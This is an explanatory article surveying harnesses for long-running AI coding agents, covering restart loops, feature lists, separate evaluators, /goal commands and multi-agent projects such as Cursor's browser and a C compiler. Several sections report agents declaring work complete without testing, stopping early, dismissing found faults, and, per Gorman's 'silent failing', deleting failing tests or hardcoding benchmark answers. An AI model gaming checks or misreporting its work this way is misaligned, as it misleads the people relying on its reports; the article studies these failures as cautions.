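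Shah guessed that developers would in future "maybe" train over "a week or a month at most". The host, Wiblin, paraphrased this more firmly in the podcast's introduction, as a present limit of "over a week at most". Shah was speaking before Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, so his estimate was already months old when it appeared.

One reader of the interview objected that OpenAI had since described models whose actions might unfold over days or even weeks, and asked whether Shah's prediction would still hold if OpenAI also trained models on episodes that long. Long-running products are weak evidence of long training episodes, because compaction lets a model run for far longer in use than it ever did in training. Long episodes are also inconvenient for training because they can't be scored until they end. Even episodes lasting several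 weeks would still fall within the month that Shah allowed.

Measuring episodes in weeks creates a different problem for Shah's argument. An agent can finish in a day what would take a team months, so a week-long episode could contain a project with the planning and delayed rewards of a much longer human one. If how far ahead a model's goals reach depends on the scale of the project rather than on elapsed time, a one-week limit is less reassuring than it sounds. Shah also concedes that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones. He doesn't expect this by default but knows of no argument that rules it out.

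## Passing work from one session to the next

After a context reset, an agent depends entirely on the files that earlier sessions left. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Such engineers would leave notes for each other, and a harness can prompt agents to do the same.

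Unlike summaries, notes don't lose detail through repeated copying, so an agent reads the same list of requirements, word for word, in its fortieth session as in its second. But at the first reset, the agent loses anything that nobody wrote down.

### The Ralph Wiggum loop

The simplest harness of this kind is a script that starts an agent with a fixed prompt, waits for it to stop, and starts it again with the same prompt. Programmers call this the "Ralph Wiggum" loop, after a slow but cheerful boy in *The Simpsons*. On a Unix command line it fits on one line:

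`while true; do agent < prompt.md; done`

Here "agent" stands for the command that starts the coding agent, and prompt.md is the file that contains the prompt.

The same prompt leads to different work each time because the files have changed. Suppose the prompt tells the agent to open a to-do list, complete the first open item, run the tests, tick the item off and stop. The agent finds 30 open items in the first session and 29 in the second, without needing any memory of the first. If a session crashes halfway through an item, the item stays open and the agent tries it again in the next session.

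Osmani thinks a programmer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a JSON file. In his view, the products Google and Anthropic have since built mostly make this pattern secure, recoverable and easy to monitor.

In *Harness design for long-running application development*, an account from Anthropic's Labs team, Rajasekaran (2026) also mentions versions that use hooks, which are small programs that a harness runs at set moments. A hook that runs when the agent tries to stop can send it the prompt again in the same session, so the agent keeps its history and the prompt repeats without a context reset.

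The script never checks the agent's work. It restarts the agent after a success, a failure or a false report of completion, and it keeps running after the last item on the to-do list until someone stops it. The usefulness of the results depends on the prompt and the to-do list, which Anthropic focused on in its own design.

### Anthropic's harness of November 2025

Anthropic's engineers first ran Claude Opus 4.5 in something close to the plain loop, across many context windows with compaction on. They gave it only a short request, such as "build a clone of claude.ai", the company's chat site. Anthropic reports that the result fell short of a production-quality web app.

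Early in the project, the agent tried to build the whole site at once. It would run out of context in the middle of a feature, leaving half-written code with no explanation. In the next session, the agent then spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the basic app to work again. Later, when several features were working, the agent would start a new session, see the progress and declare the job done.

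Anthropic's solution uses an "initializer agent" for the first session and a "coding agent" for every session after it. The two have the same tools and standing instructions and, according to a footnote, differ only in their opening prompt.

The initializer expands the user's request into a list of every feature the finished product should have. For the claude.ai clone, the list had more than 200 features. Each entry has a description, steps for checking the feature, and a field called "passes", which starts as false. One entry requires the "New Chat" button to create a new conversation, and its steps include clicking the button and checking that the conversation appears in the sidebar.

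The initializer also writes a setup script that starts the app and creates a progress file where agents log their work. It then makes a first commit in git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. A commit is a saved snapshot with a short message, so an agent that breaks something can go back to an earlier one.

Each later session follows a routine:

1. The agent checks which folder it is in, because it may edit files only there.
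2. It reads the progress file and the git history to find out what recent sessions did.
3. It reads the feature list and chooses the most important feature that doesn't yet pass.
4. It starts the app with the setup script, tests the basic functions and repairs anything an earlier session broke.
5. It builds the chosen feature and tests it in a browser.
6. It changes the feature's "passes" field to true, commits the code with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress file.

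The fourth step saves work later because an agent that adds a feature to a broken app will probably make the damage worse. Anthropic wants every session to end with code that a developer could merge into the main version without cleaning it up.

The feature list addresses both failures Anthropic saw. An agent that must choose one entry is less likely to attempt everything at once, and it has less reason to declare the project finished when 140 entries are still marked as failing. The programmer whose agent skipped the payment pages during a migration would have found them on such a list, marked as failing, if the initializer had included them.

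An agent could make the list useless by rewriting it. Anthropic's prompt therefore allows the agent to change only the "passes" field and includes a warning that removing or editing tests is unacceptable. Anthropic also chose JSON over Markdown because the model was less likely to improperly change or overwrite a JSON file. AI Engineer (2026), a summary of a talk by Anthropic staff, also reports this preference.

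A third failure was that Claude marked features as complete without testing them properly. It might test pieces of the code separately, or send the server a request, and not notice that the feature didn't work from beginning to end. Anthropic gave it a tool for operating a browser and told it to test the app the way a person would. Anthropic says this improved performance dramatically. Claude still couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

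Anthropic reported that improvement without publishing a success rate for the harness or a measured comparison with the plain loop. It had also tuned the design for web apps. It described consistent progress across context windows as an open problem, although VentureBeat reported that the company believed it had solved this problem for its own agent software.

A package on PyPI, a public index of Python software, follows the same design and gives an idea of the time involved. It warns users that each coding session can take five to 15 minutes and that building all 200 features typically takes many hours. If each session completed exactly one feature, the total would be between

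200 × 5 minutes ≈ 17 hours and 200 × 15 minutes = 50 hours.

Even the 50-hour run would consist of sessions no longer than 15 minutes.

In this design, the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes. If its tests miss a fault in one feature out of 20, an app with 200 features ends up with about ten that are broken but marked as working, and later sessions have little reason to recheck them.

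### Context anxiety

Anthropic also had a reason for resets that was specific to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model started to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window, a behavior Rajasekaran calls "context anxiety". An agent with ten features left to build might finish two, write a closing summary and stop, even though the harness could have made room for the other eight.

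Even after compaction, the model may keep behaving as if it were about to run out of space. Rajasekaran found this behaviour so strong in Sonnet 4.5 that the harness needed resets, which give the model a clean context window. But resets make the harness slower and more complicated, and each new session uses tokens to catch up. The handoff files must also contain enough information for the next session to continue the work.

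Anthropic had launched this model with the claim of more than 30 hours of focus. The two reports are compatible, because the launch announcement didn't explain how Anthropic had set up the 30-hour work, and a chain of fresh sessions could have produced it. If so, the harness accounts for much of what Anthropic credited to the model.

### Planner, generator and evaluator

By March 2026 Rajasekaran was working on the other weakness of the November design, the agent's judgment of its own work. An agent asked to evaluate something it has just made tends to praise it confidently, even if a person can easily see that it is mediocre. The problem is worst in design, where no test gives a yes-or-no answer, but Rajasekaran also saw poor judgment on tasks whose results could be tested.

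One likely cause is that the agent's context contains its reasons for each decision, which make the finished work look justified. A reviewer with a fresh context sees only the result. Cognition has some evidence for this explanation, since it found that its reviewing agent works best when it shares no context beforehand with the coding agent, Devin. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, and Cognition classes about 58% of these bugs as severe. These figures come from Cognition, which sells both agents.

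A separate evaluator is still a language model and tends to be generous to text and code that language models write. But Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

The first trials were in web design. A generator built a page, and an evaluator opened it in a browser, scored it against four written criteria and wrote a critique for the next attempt. Originality and overall design counted for more than technical execution, which Claude already did well. A full run had 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours.

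In one run, the agents worked on a website for a fictional Dutch art museum. By the ninth round, the generator had produced a tidy page with a dark theme. In the tenth, it discarded that page and built a 3D gallery where visitors move between rooms through doorways. But Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

For whole applications, Rajasekaran added a planner, which turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The planner leaves out detailed technical decisions because a mistake in one would affect everything the generator built on it. The generator then builds one feature at a time in stretches called sprints. After each sprint, the evaluator clicks through the running app, tests the server and database, and grades the work on several criteria. If any grade is below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator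 receives a detailed account of what went wrong.

Because the specification is deliberately general, the two agents agree before each sprint on what will count as done. The generator writes a file proposing what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator replies in writing, and they go back and forth until they agree. Rajasekaran calls the result a sprint contract. The generator writes code only after the contract is settled, which prevents it from defining success as whatever it happened to build.

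These contracts can be very detailed. In a project to build a retro video game maker, the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor. One of the project's criteria required a tool that fills a rectangle with tiles when the user drags the mouse. The evaluator tried the tool, found that it placed tiles only where the drag began and ended, and traced the fault to a function that existed but didn't run properly when the user released the mouse button.

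The evaluator needed several rounds of work to reach this standard. In Anthropic's early runs, Claude would find a real fault, dismiss it as unimportant and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for decisions that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions to correct them. The six-hour run that followed had no human reviewer, but the evaluator relied on Rajasekaran's revised instructions.

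Rajasekaran reports these running times and costs:

| Harness | Model | Product | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | Game maker | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Planner, generator and evaluator, with sprints | Claude Opus 4.5 | Game maker | 6 hours | $200 |
| Planner, generator and evaluator, without sprints | Claude Opus 4.6 | Music program | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

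Both game makers started from the same one-sentence request. The single agent's version looked reasonable at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. Rajasekaran could play in the full harness's version, although the character overlapped with a platform after landing on it and a wall too high to jump over blocked the way.

The full harness took 18 times as long and cost 22 times as much as the single agent, so one would expect it to do better. It also worked from a planner's specification of 16 features, while the single agent had one sentence. A fairer test would have given the single agent the same specification and restarted it until it had also spent $200, to show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator rather than the extra time and planning. Rajasekaran also reports only one run of each, so some of the difference could be luck.

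### OpenAI's 25-hour run

OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a 25-hour run in which the agent, GPT-5.3-Codex, relied mainly on written notes. It used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code for a design tool. Four files guided the work: a product specification, a plan, instructions for carrying out the plan, and a status record.

The specification and plan serve much the same purpose as Anthropic's feature list, and the status record corresponds to its progress file. Compaction leaves all four files intact.

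The code grew at an average of 20 lines a minute, and the run used more than 400 tokens for each line. A line of code usually takes only a dozen or so tokens, so most of the tokens must have gone to work such as reading files, planning, testing and rewriting. The total probably leaves out most of the history that Codex resends at every pass, which can add up to more than 13 million tokens before a single context window is full.

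The run was a single demonstration by one developer, and OpenAI didn't call the result production-ready. The line count doesn't measure quality, since an agent that duplicates its own code will produce more lines than one that reuses it.

### Which parts become unnecessary

Rajasekaran argues that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about something the model can't do alone. *Scaling Managed Agents*, which introduces Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, warns that such assumptions become outdated as models improve, and uses context anxiety as its example. Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so Rajasekaran removed the resets and let the agents work in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic had published the design with resets four months earlier.

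It is hard to tell which parts of a harness a new model has made unnecessary. Rajasekaran first cut the harness back drastically, but the results got worse, and it wasn't clear which of the missing parts had mattered. Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, the sprints were unnecessary because the generator could work coherently for more than two hours without them. The planner was still useful, because without it the generator started coding immediately and built an app with fewer features.

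Rajasekaran also kept the evaluator but had it check a complete build instead of each sprint. Rajasekaran's breakdown of the music program's costs gives an idea of what this checking involves:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First check | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second check | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
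| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third check | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |

The three checks cost $10.39, or about 8% of the total. They also led to two rounds of repairs by the generator, which cost another $42.77. Checking and repairs together made up about 43% of the total.

The repairs were substantial. After the first build, the evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline, a basic function of a music program. After the second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The evaluator was less useful with the music itself, because Claude can't hear.

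Rajasekaran considers the evaluator an unnecessary expense for tasks that Opus 4.6 already does reliably. Those tasks are hard to identify in advance, so a customer who leaves out the evaluator to save money may find out whether the generator needed it only by using the finished product.

Handoffs are still necessary despite better models. A programmer wrote on slhck.info in July 2026 that Claude Code and Codex could keep going for far longer than seemed likely a year earlier, but that one session still couldn't take on an entire project. The programmer said the limiting factor was context, "both for the model and for me".

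Handoff files are worth keeping even when the model no longer needs them, because a person can read only so much of a long transcript. Someone can open a progress file mid-run to see what the last session did, then check the feature list to see what still fails. If a harness stops writing these files because compaction works well enough, that person has to search hours of transcript for the same information.

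## Goal commands and stopping conditions

A Ralph Wiggum loop restarts an agent until somebody stops the loop. In 2026 the makers of coding agents built similar loops into their products and added a stopping condition. The user types /goal and describes a result. If the agent ends a turn without reaching that result, the harness starts another turn. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* contrasts this with an ordinary prompt, after which the agent does the next thing, reports and waits.

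OpenAI added /goal to Codex CLI as an experiment on April 30, 2026. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, called it OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop. It became generally available on May 21, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI v0.133*. Claude Code had added its own /goal command the week before (Anthropic, *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026*, 2026). A Cursor customer then asked for a similar command in the forum post *Add Autonomous “Goal Mode” Similar to Claude Code’s /goal*, and Cursor announced its version on August 19.

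OpenAI recommends goals to people who type "keep going" or "run the benchmark again" after every turn. Typing those messages is tedious, but each one also gives them a chance to look at the work.

### How a Codex goal continues and stops

Codex attaches a goal to one thread, OpenAI's word for a session, and keeps a record of its objective, budget, progress and state. OpenAI's guide describes four states:

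| State | Who or what sets it | What Codex does |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The user or the model starts a goal, or the user resumes one | Starts new turns by itself |
| Paused | The user, or an interruption | Waits for the user |
| Complete | The model, after checking the evidence | Stops |
| Budget-limited | The system, when the budget runs out | Summarises progress and begins no new work |

The user can also clear a goal. 60ke's analysis of the source code, *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, lists two more states in later versions, "blocked" and "usage-limited". According to the tool description reproduced on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, the model may set "blocked" itself, but only after the same obstacle has recurred in at least three consecutive turns. A task that is merely slow or difficult doesn't qualify. The description also forbids the model to mark a goal complete just because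 the budget is nearly gone.

Codex starts a new turn only if the goal is active and within budget, the previous turn has ended, no other work is pending in the thread, and no user message is waiting. A turn spent only on planning doesn't trigger another. If an automatic turn includes no tool call, Codex holds back the next one, so that an agent with nothing left to try doesn't keep producing text at the customer's expense.

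Before it marks a goal complete, the model has to check the objective against evidence such as files, test results and benchmark output. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, the model turns the objective into concrete deliverables, lists the evidence that each requirement needs, inspects the actual files and test output, and confirms that the evidence covers every requirement. The model is auditing its own work, and because Codex requests the audit through a prompt, the audit's quality also depends on how well the model follows instructions.

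### A checkout that responds too slowly

In OpenAI's main example, the goal is to bring an online checkout's p95 latency, the response time that 95% of requests stay within, below 120 milliseconds on a benchmark while the correctness tests keep passing. The agent has reduced the latency from 180 ms to 135 ms.

After an ordinary prompt, the agent might stop here and report a 25% improvement. With a goal, Codex starts another turn because 135 ms is still above the 120 ms target. A fuller version of OpenAI's goal has the agent record its changes, the benchmark result and the best experiment to try next before it continues. Suppose the agent has already stopped the checkout from loading each customer's record twice, and a slow database query now takes up most of the time. It rewrites the query, then runs the benchmark and the correctness tests again. If latency falls to 118 ms but a test fails,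 the goal is still unmet and the agent has to repair or undo the change.

If the benchmark can't run, perhaps because its database is down, the agent must report the obstacle rather than declare success. Rewriting a slow query doesn't prove that the checkout now responds in under 120 ms. OpenAI's fuller goal requires the agent to stop in this case and list what it tried, what evidence it has, what is blocking it and what it needs from the user.

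If the token budget runs out while checkout still takes 135 ms, Codex stops substantive work, summarises the progress and obstacles, and identifies the next useful step. The goal's state becomes budget-limited. Checkout is faster but still misses the target, and the user can decide whether to pay for cutting another 15 ms.

How far a budget stretches depends on what counts against it. Vaughan, in *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem*, gives a sample configuration with a limit of 500,000 tokens and a reminder to the model every 50,000. It assigns separate weights to the text the model reads and the text it writes. Suppose each pass through the agent loop adds 1,000 tokens to the history. If only new text counted, the budget would last 500 passes. If all the history that Codex resends counted in full, 31 passes would use

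1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 31) = 496,000 tokens

and the 32nd would exceed the limit. By the other method of counting, the agent would have used only 31,000 tokens by then, too few even for the first reminder. Either way, the budget limits what a customer can lose on a goal that the agent can't reach.

### Goals in Claude Code and Cursor

In Claude Code, a separate model decides whether the agent has met the goal. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that after each turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default one from the Haiku series. This evaluator returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible", with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent receives the reason as guidance for its next turn.

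Claude Code's evaluator didn't write the code it judges, whereas the Codex model audits its own work. The Codex model can inspect everything, but Claude Code's evaluator can't open files or run commands, so it can judge only from what appears in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to name a check whose output the agent will display, such as a test command that finishes without errors.

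Claude Code users can limit a goal by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns", which the evaluator also judges from the conversation. The harness stops the loop if the agent goes several turns without using a tool. Some errors, including an exhausted credit balance, end the goal. After a dropped connection, the harness retries up to three times before pausing the goal.

Claude Code also has a check-in for background work. If the agent starts a long test in the background and ends its turn, the harness postpones the evaluation until the test finishes. If the goal is still waiting after 30 minutes, the harness lists the running tasks and prompts the agent to read their output, keep waiting if they are progressing, and fix or stop any that are stuck. The next check-in comes an hour later, and subsequent ones come every two hours. In an idle session, the harness starts at most three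 before it needs a new message from the user. If a test begins at 18:00 and hangs, the check-ins would come at 18:30, 19:30 and 21:30. If the agent wrongly judged each time that the test was progressing, it could then wait until morning. The check-ins don't alert a person, and an agent that works for eight hours without a pause never receives one.

A goal doesn't change which actions need approval. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent still stops to ask, but when a user combines a goal with auto mode, the agent doesn't wait for a person to approve individual actions or start the next turn.

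Cursor says its goal command gives the agent a long-lived objective to work on "until it's fully complete", and suggests the goal "fix all flaky tests and make CI green". Flaky tests sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, and CI is the system that runs a project's tests automatically. Cursor doesn't explain in the announcement who or what decides that the objective is complete. In the terminal version, the goal continues while the session is idle and pauses when the user presses Ctrl+C. Cursor later let the agent mark a goal complete when the user asks it to stop, so a goal marked complete may be one the user gave up on.

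In *Goal command on cli*, an early user, chrwc, wrote that a goal had been running for a day and that only the spending logs showed any activity. The goal finally stopped when chrwc swore at the agent. Cursor confirmed in reply that the usage page was the only place outside the terminal where such a goal's activity appeared.

Kilo, another coding agent, labels a finished goal "model-reported". Its *Session Goals* explains that the company doesn't independently verify the result and that users should review it. Kilo also disables clarifying questions while a goal is active, so the agent makes safe, reversible decisions instead. This lengthens unattended runs, since an agent that can't ask which date format to keep has to choose one and continue.

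### Whether the condition is really true

A stopping condition is only as good as the test behind it, and repetition makes a weak test weaker. Suppose the checkout's true p95 latency is 125 ms, but the benchmark varies enough that 16% of measurements fall below 120. One measurement would probably show that the goal is unmet. An agent that makes ten useless changes and measures after each one has a probability of

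1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.83

of seeing at least one passing result, and it stops when it does. Requiring three passing measurements in a row would reduce the chance of a false pass on any one change to about 0.4%. OpenAI advises users to specify in the goal how the agent should handle an unreliable benchmark. Cursor's suggested goal has the same problem, because flaky tests can all pass once without anyone having fixed them.

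Stopping conditions can also be too easy to meet. In *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes setting agents to look for bugs in heavily audited open-source software. More than once, the agents reported "no bugs found". Trail of Bits now treats that as an intermediate result and writes into the goal that agents must keep looking. It also gives agents a file that defines a valid bug, and it assigns each agent only one outcome, because agents told both to find bugs and to increase test coverage pursued the two unevenly.

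Some tasks have no clear pass-or-fail test. OpenAI had Codex try to reproduce a finance paper whose random seeds and saved models were unavailable, which ruled out an exact replay. The goal required a report that separated reproduced results from approximate and blocked ones, so the agent could finish with a partial reproduction without claiming a full one.

Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, argues that many apparent successes are failures nobody noticed. Gorman, who trains programmers, accepts that some people do leave agents alone for hours or days, but writes that in the cases he was reasonably sure of, the agents hadn't done the work reliably. An agent may delete a failing test, remove it from the build, or write the expected answer directly into the code, then report success and build further work on the fault. Gorman calls this "silent failing". In the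 checkout example, an agent could store ready-made answers to the benchmark's requests. Latency would fall below 120 ms and every test would pass, but real customers would wait as long as before.

For evidence, Gorman points to mutation testing, a way of measuring how well a program's tests detect mistakes. A tool makes small changes to the program, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered copy. Suppose a shop gives free delivery on orders of at least $50, and the tool changes "at least" to "more than". If the tests try only orders of $20 and $80, they pass on both versions and miss the change. A test with an order of exactly $50 would catch it. If the tool makes 200 such changes and the tests catch 120, the mutation score is 60%. The method is useful for agents' work because an agent often writes both the program and its tests, and may make the same wrong assumption in each.

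Gorman writes that mutation testing "usually reveals" a high probability that the code is broken without its owners knowing, but he gives no scores and doesn't identify the projects. Mutation testing alone can't establish this, because a low score shows only that a mistake could go unnoticed. He also cites a web browser and a C compiler from experiments at Cursor and Anthropic, and says neither worked.

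His argument is more convincing as a warning about weak tests than as a claim about all long runs. He sees no corroborated case of reliable long-run autonomy, but Anthropic's agents had finished their Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem two months earlier, largely autonomously by Anthropic's account. That success shows that a long run can produce sound work when the final check is strict enough, though one case doesn't establish reliability and most commercial software has no check comparable to Lean.

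Gorman also has anecdotal support from users. In the OpenAI forum post *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, a user complains that Codex described components as complete without running the final live test, and that tests labelled "integration" used only simulated parts.

Vaughan worries about similar failures, including tests that merely confirm the agent's output, but thinks explicit evidence and human review can address them. Before the run, the user writes down the requirements and defines "done" as a command that anyone can run. A second file pairs each requirement with a check and its expected result, and a third holds the agent's log of what happened. A separate agent, which can't see the first agent's reasoning or edit anything, then reviews the code and passes its findings to a person.

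This would catch some of the tricks Gorman describes, depending on how carefully the user writes the checks. A check that requires 142 passing tests would expose a deleted test, but one that only requires the test command to run without errors would not. Vaughan's sample file uses the weaker kind of check, although the sample log records the test count. The reviewing agent might still notice the deletion, but Vaughan gives no figures for how many faults the arrangement catches. Users could also run mutation testing themselves and include a minimum score in the goal.

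OpenAI's advice on human review is inconsistent. *Follow a goal* tells users to treat a goal as "a background task you don't need to monitor", since Codex stops when it is confident that it has reached the condition. *Using Goals in Codex* is stricter and says the model's belief that it is probably done isn't enough. Even a user who ignores the run has to check the result. For the checkout, that could mean rerunning the benchmark a few times, confirming that the agent left the tests alone and reading the new query, which would take perhaps an hour. Vaughan cites a run of more than 15 hours that made extensive changes to the server side of an application, which its owner couldn't easily verify.

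## Many agents on one project for days or weeks

A goal command keeps a single agent working until one job is done. The projects that ran for a week or more in 2026 used many agents at once. When an agent finished its piece of work, another with an empty context window replaced it. Only the shared git repository, which held the code, lasted for the whole project.

Dividing the work is the harder problem. Two agents that fix the same bug waste half their effort, and if both edit the same file, one may overwrite the other's fix.

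### Cursor's three designs

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the engineer Wilson Lin describes three designs that Cursor tried in turn. In the first, all agents had equal status. Each read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its own entry. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but some agents held it too long or forgot to release it, and others changed the file without acquiring the lock. Even when the lock worked, agents spent most of their time waiting, and 20 of them completed as much work as two or three.

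A single lock on the whole file would explain the ceiling of two or three agents. Suppose each agent holds the lock for a fraction f of its working time. Only one agent can hold it at a time, so the group can't work faster than 1/f agents that never wait. A ceiling of two or three would mean that f was between a third and a half, and that adding more agents would only have lengthened the queue.

Cursor then switched to optimistic concurrency control, a method borrowed from databases. An agent could read the file at any time, but its attempt to change the file failed if another agent had changed it since, and it then had to read the file again. This was more robust, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for a whole feature, and the work went on for long periods without progress. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy.

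The third design divides the agents into planners, workers and a judge. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and they can start sub-planners for particular areas. Workers each take one task, complete it and add their changes to the shared code without consulting other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Anthropic's harness similarly has a planner, a generator and an evaluator, but Cursor's has hundreds of workers building at the same time.

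Cursor also tried an integrator agent to check quality and resolve conflicts between workers' changes, but dropped it because it delayed the other agents. Lin thinks the prompts mattered more than the harness or the model. Still, GPT-5.2 kept to its instructions over long periods, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

With the third design, agents spent close to a week writing a web browser of more than a million lines. In another experiment, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own product from the Solid interface framework to React, with 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The result passed Cursor's automated tests, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

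### The dispute over the browser

Lin's post showed the browser in a short video and linked to its code, but didn't explain how to run it. Two days later, a programmer who blogs as embedding-shapes reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) that trying to compile the code, or translate it into a program that can run, produced 34 errors. The project's automated checks were also failing, and embedding-shapes couldn't find a commit among the last 100 that compiled cleanly. The programmer conceded that Cursor had never claimed to have a working browser, but objected that the company had given that impression, and proposed a modest standard, that the code should compile and display a simple page.

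Cursor soon met that standard. By January 19 the repository contained instructions, and Willison (2026) followed them on a Mac and got a working browser window, which he described in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's homepage and his own blog were legible and mostly correct, but the tab's name was garbled and a huge plus sign appeared near Google's search button. Willison took these glitches as a sign that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

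In an interview that Willison published on January 23 (Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026), Lin said Cursor had deliberately tolerated compile errors in the project, called FastRender. If every commit had to compile, agents would have to wait for one another, so the harness let small errors through and other agents usually fixed them within a few commits. He said errors kept appearing at a stable rate but didn't accumulate.

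His answer fits what embedding-shapes found. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were making thousands of commits an hour. At 2,000 an hour, the last 100 commits would cover three minutes. If one agent always introduces a new error before another has fixed the previous one, the code may never compile, even if each error is fixed quickly. But Cursor should still have found a version that worked before publishing the code.

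The browser was also less complete and less original than "from scratch" suggests. An agent switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because other agents were still writing the engine for it. Agents also brought in Taffy, an existing library that handles part of page layout. Lin said he had never specified which parts the agents should write themselves. Nobody could have corrected this during a run, because people can stop Cursor's system but can't give it new instructions. Lin said the longest run lasted about a week, so the three-week React migration may have been several runs.

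Fortune (2026) asked whether such a system could keep making progress for days without drifting from its task, and reported that the answer was "mostly yes". That is a fair reading of the coordination experiment. Lin told Willison that the browser was an experiment and that Cursor never meant anyone to use it. Gorman's later claim that the browser didn't work is overstated, though without JavaScript it can't run much of the modern web.

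embedding-shapes answered with an experiment as well, which Willison (2026) describes in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*. In three days, embedding-shapes and a single Codex agent wrote a browser that displays ordinary pages in 20,000 lines, compared with about 1.6 million for FastRender. It used no outside Rust libraries. Willison had expected such a project to need an elaborate harness and millions of lines, and concluded that one agent and a talented engineer were enough for a solid basic version. The comparison doesn't show that 2,000 agents are useless, since embedding-shapes directed the single agent throughout and Cursor's agents worked without direction. It is one more reason not to judge agents' work by the number of lines.

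### A C compiler from sixteen agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, described in February 2026 how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler without planners or a judge. Each agent ran in a Ralph Wiggum loop, inside its own isolated container and without internet access. The agents communicated only through what they left in the repository.

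An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git rejected the second claim, and that agent had to choose another task. Cursor's locks had failed with 20 agents. Carlini's probably worked because each task had its own lock, so an agent that found one task taken could start another instead of waiting.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. Even if all 16 agents worked around the clock, the average session lasted only

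16 × 14 × 24 / 2,000 ≈ 2.7 hours.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. He collected high-quality test suites for compilers and wrote scripts that checked whether the new compiler could build well-known open-source programs. Long outputs would have filled the agents' context windows, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file. Agents also couldn't tell how much time was passing and would spend hours on testing, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent kept the same sample so that it could notice when it had broken something, and the samples differed between agents so that the group still covered everything.

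While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. The agents couldn't divide up the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in the same way because it works only as a whole. All 16 ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so they did no better than a single agent would have.

Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by using GCC, an established C compiler. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in that selection. If it failed, the test could narrow the search by recompiling some of the selected files with GCC and trying the kernel again. Different agents could then look for different faults in different files. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were combined, and finding these required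 a further search for such pairs.

The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines and passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including one written for GCC. It can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families. For one of them, it still needs GCC for an early stage of booting, because its own code for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. The programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations are all switched off. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes. He still couldn't remove several of the compiler's limitations, and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities.

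The compiler project covered in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) involved some human intervention. Carlini didn't approve the agents' individual actions, but he watched for recurring mistakes and wrote new tests to expose them. He also gave some agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code. According to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler project LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

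### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Jarred Sumner wrote it in the language Zig, and Anthropic, whose Claude Code runs on it, bought the company in December 2025. Programmers who use Zig manage memory themselves, and their mistakes caused leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before a program runs. Sumner estimates that moving 535,496 lines to Rust by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, and he says the company would never have done it.

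*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents using an early version of Claude Fable 5 rewrote Bun's Zig code in Rust in 11 days that May. Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

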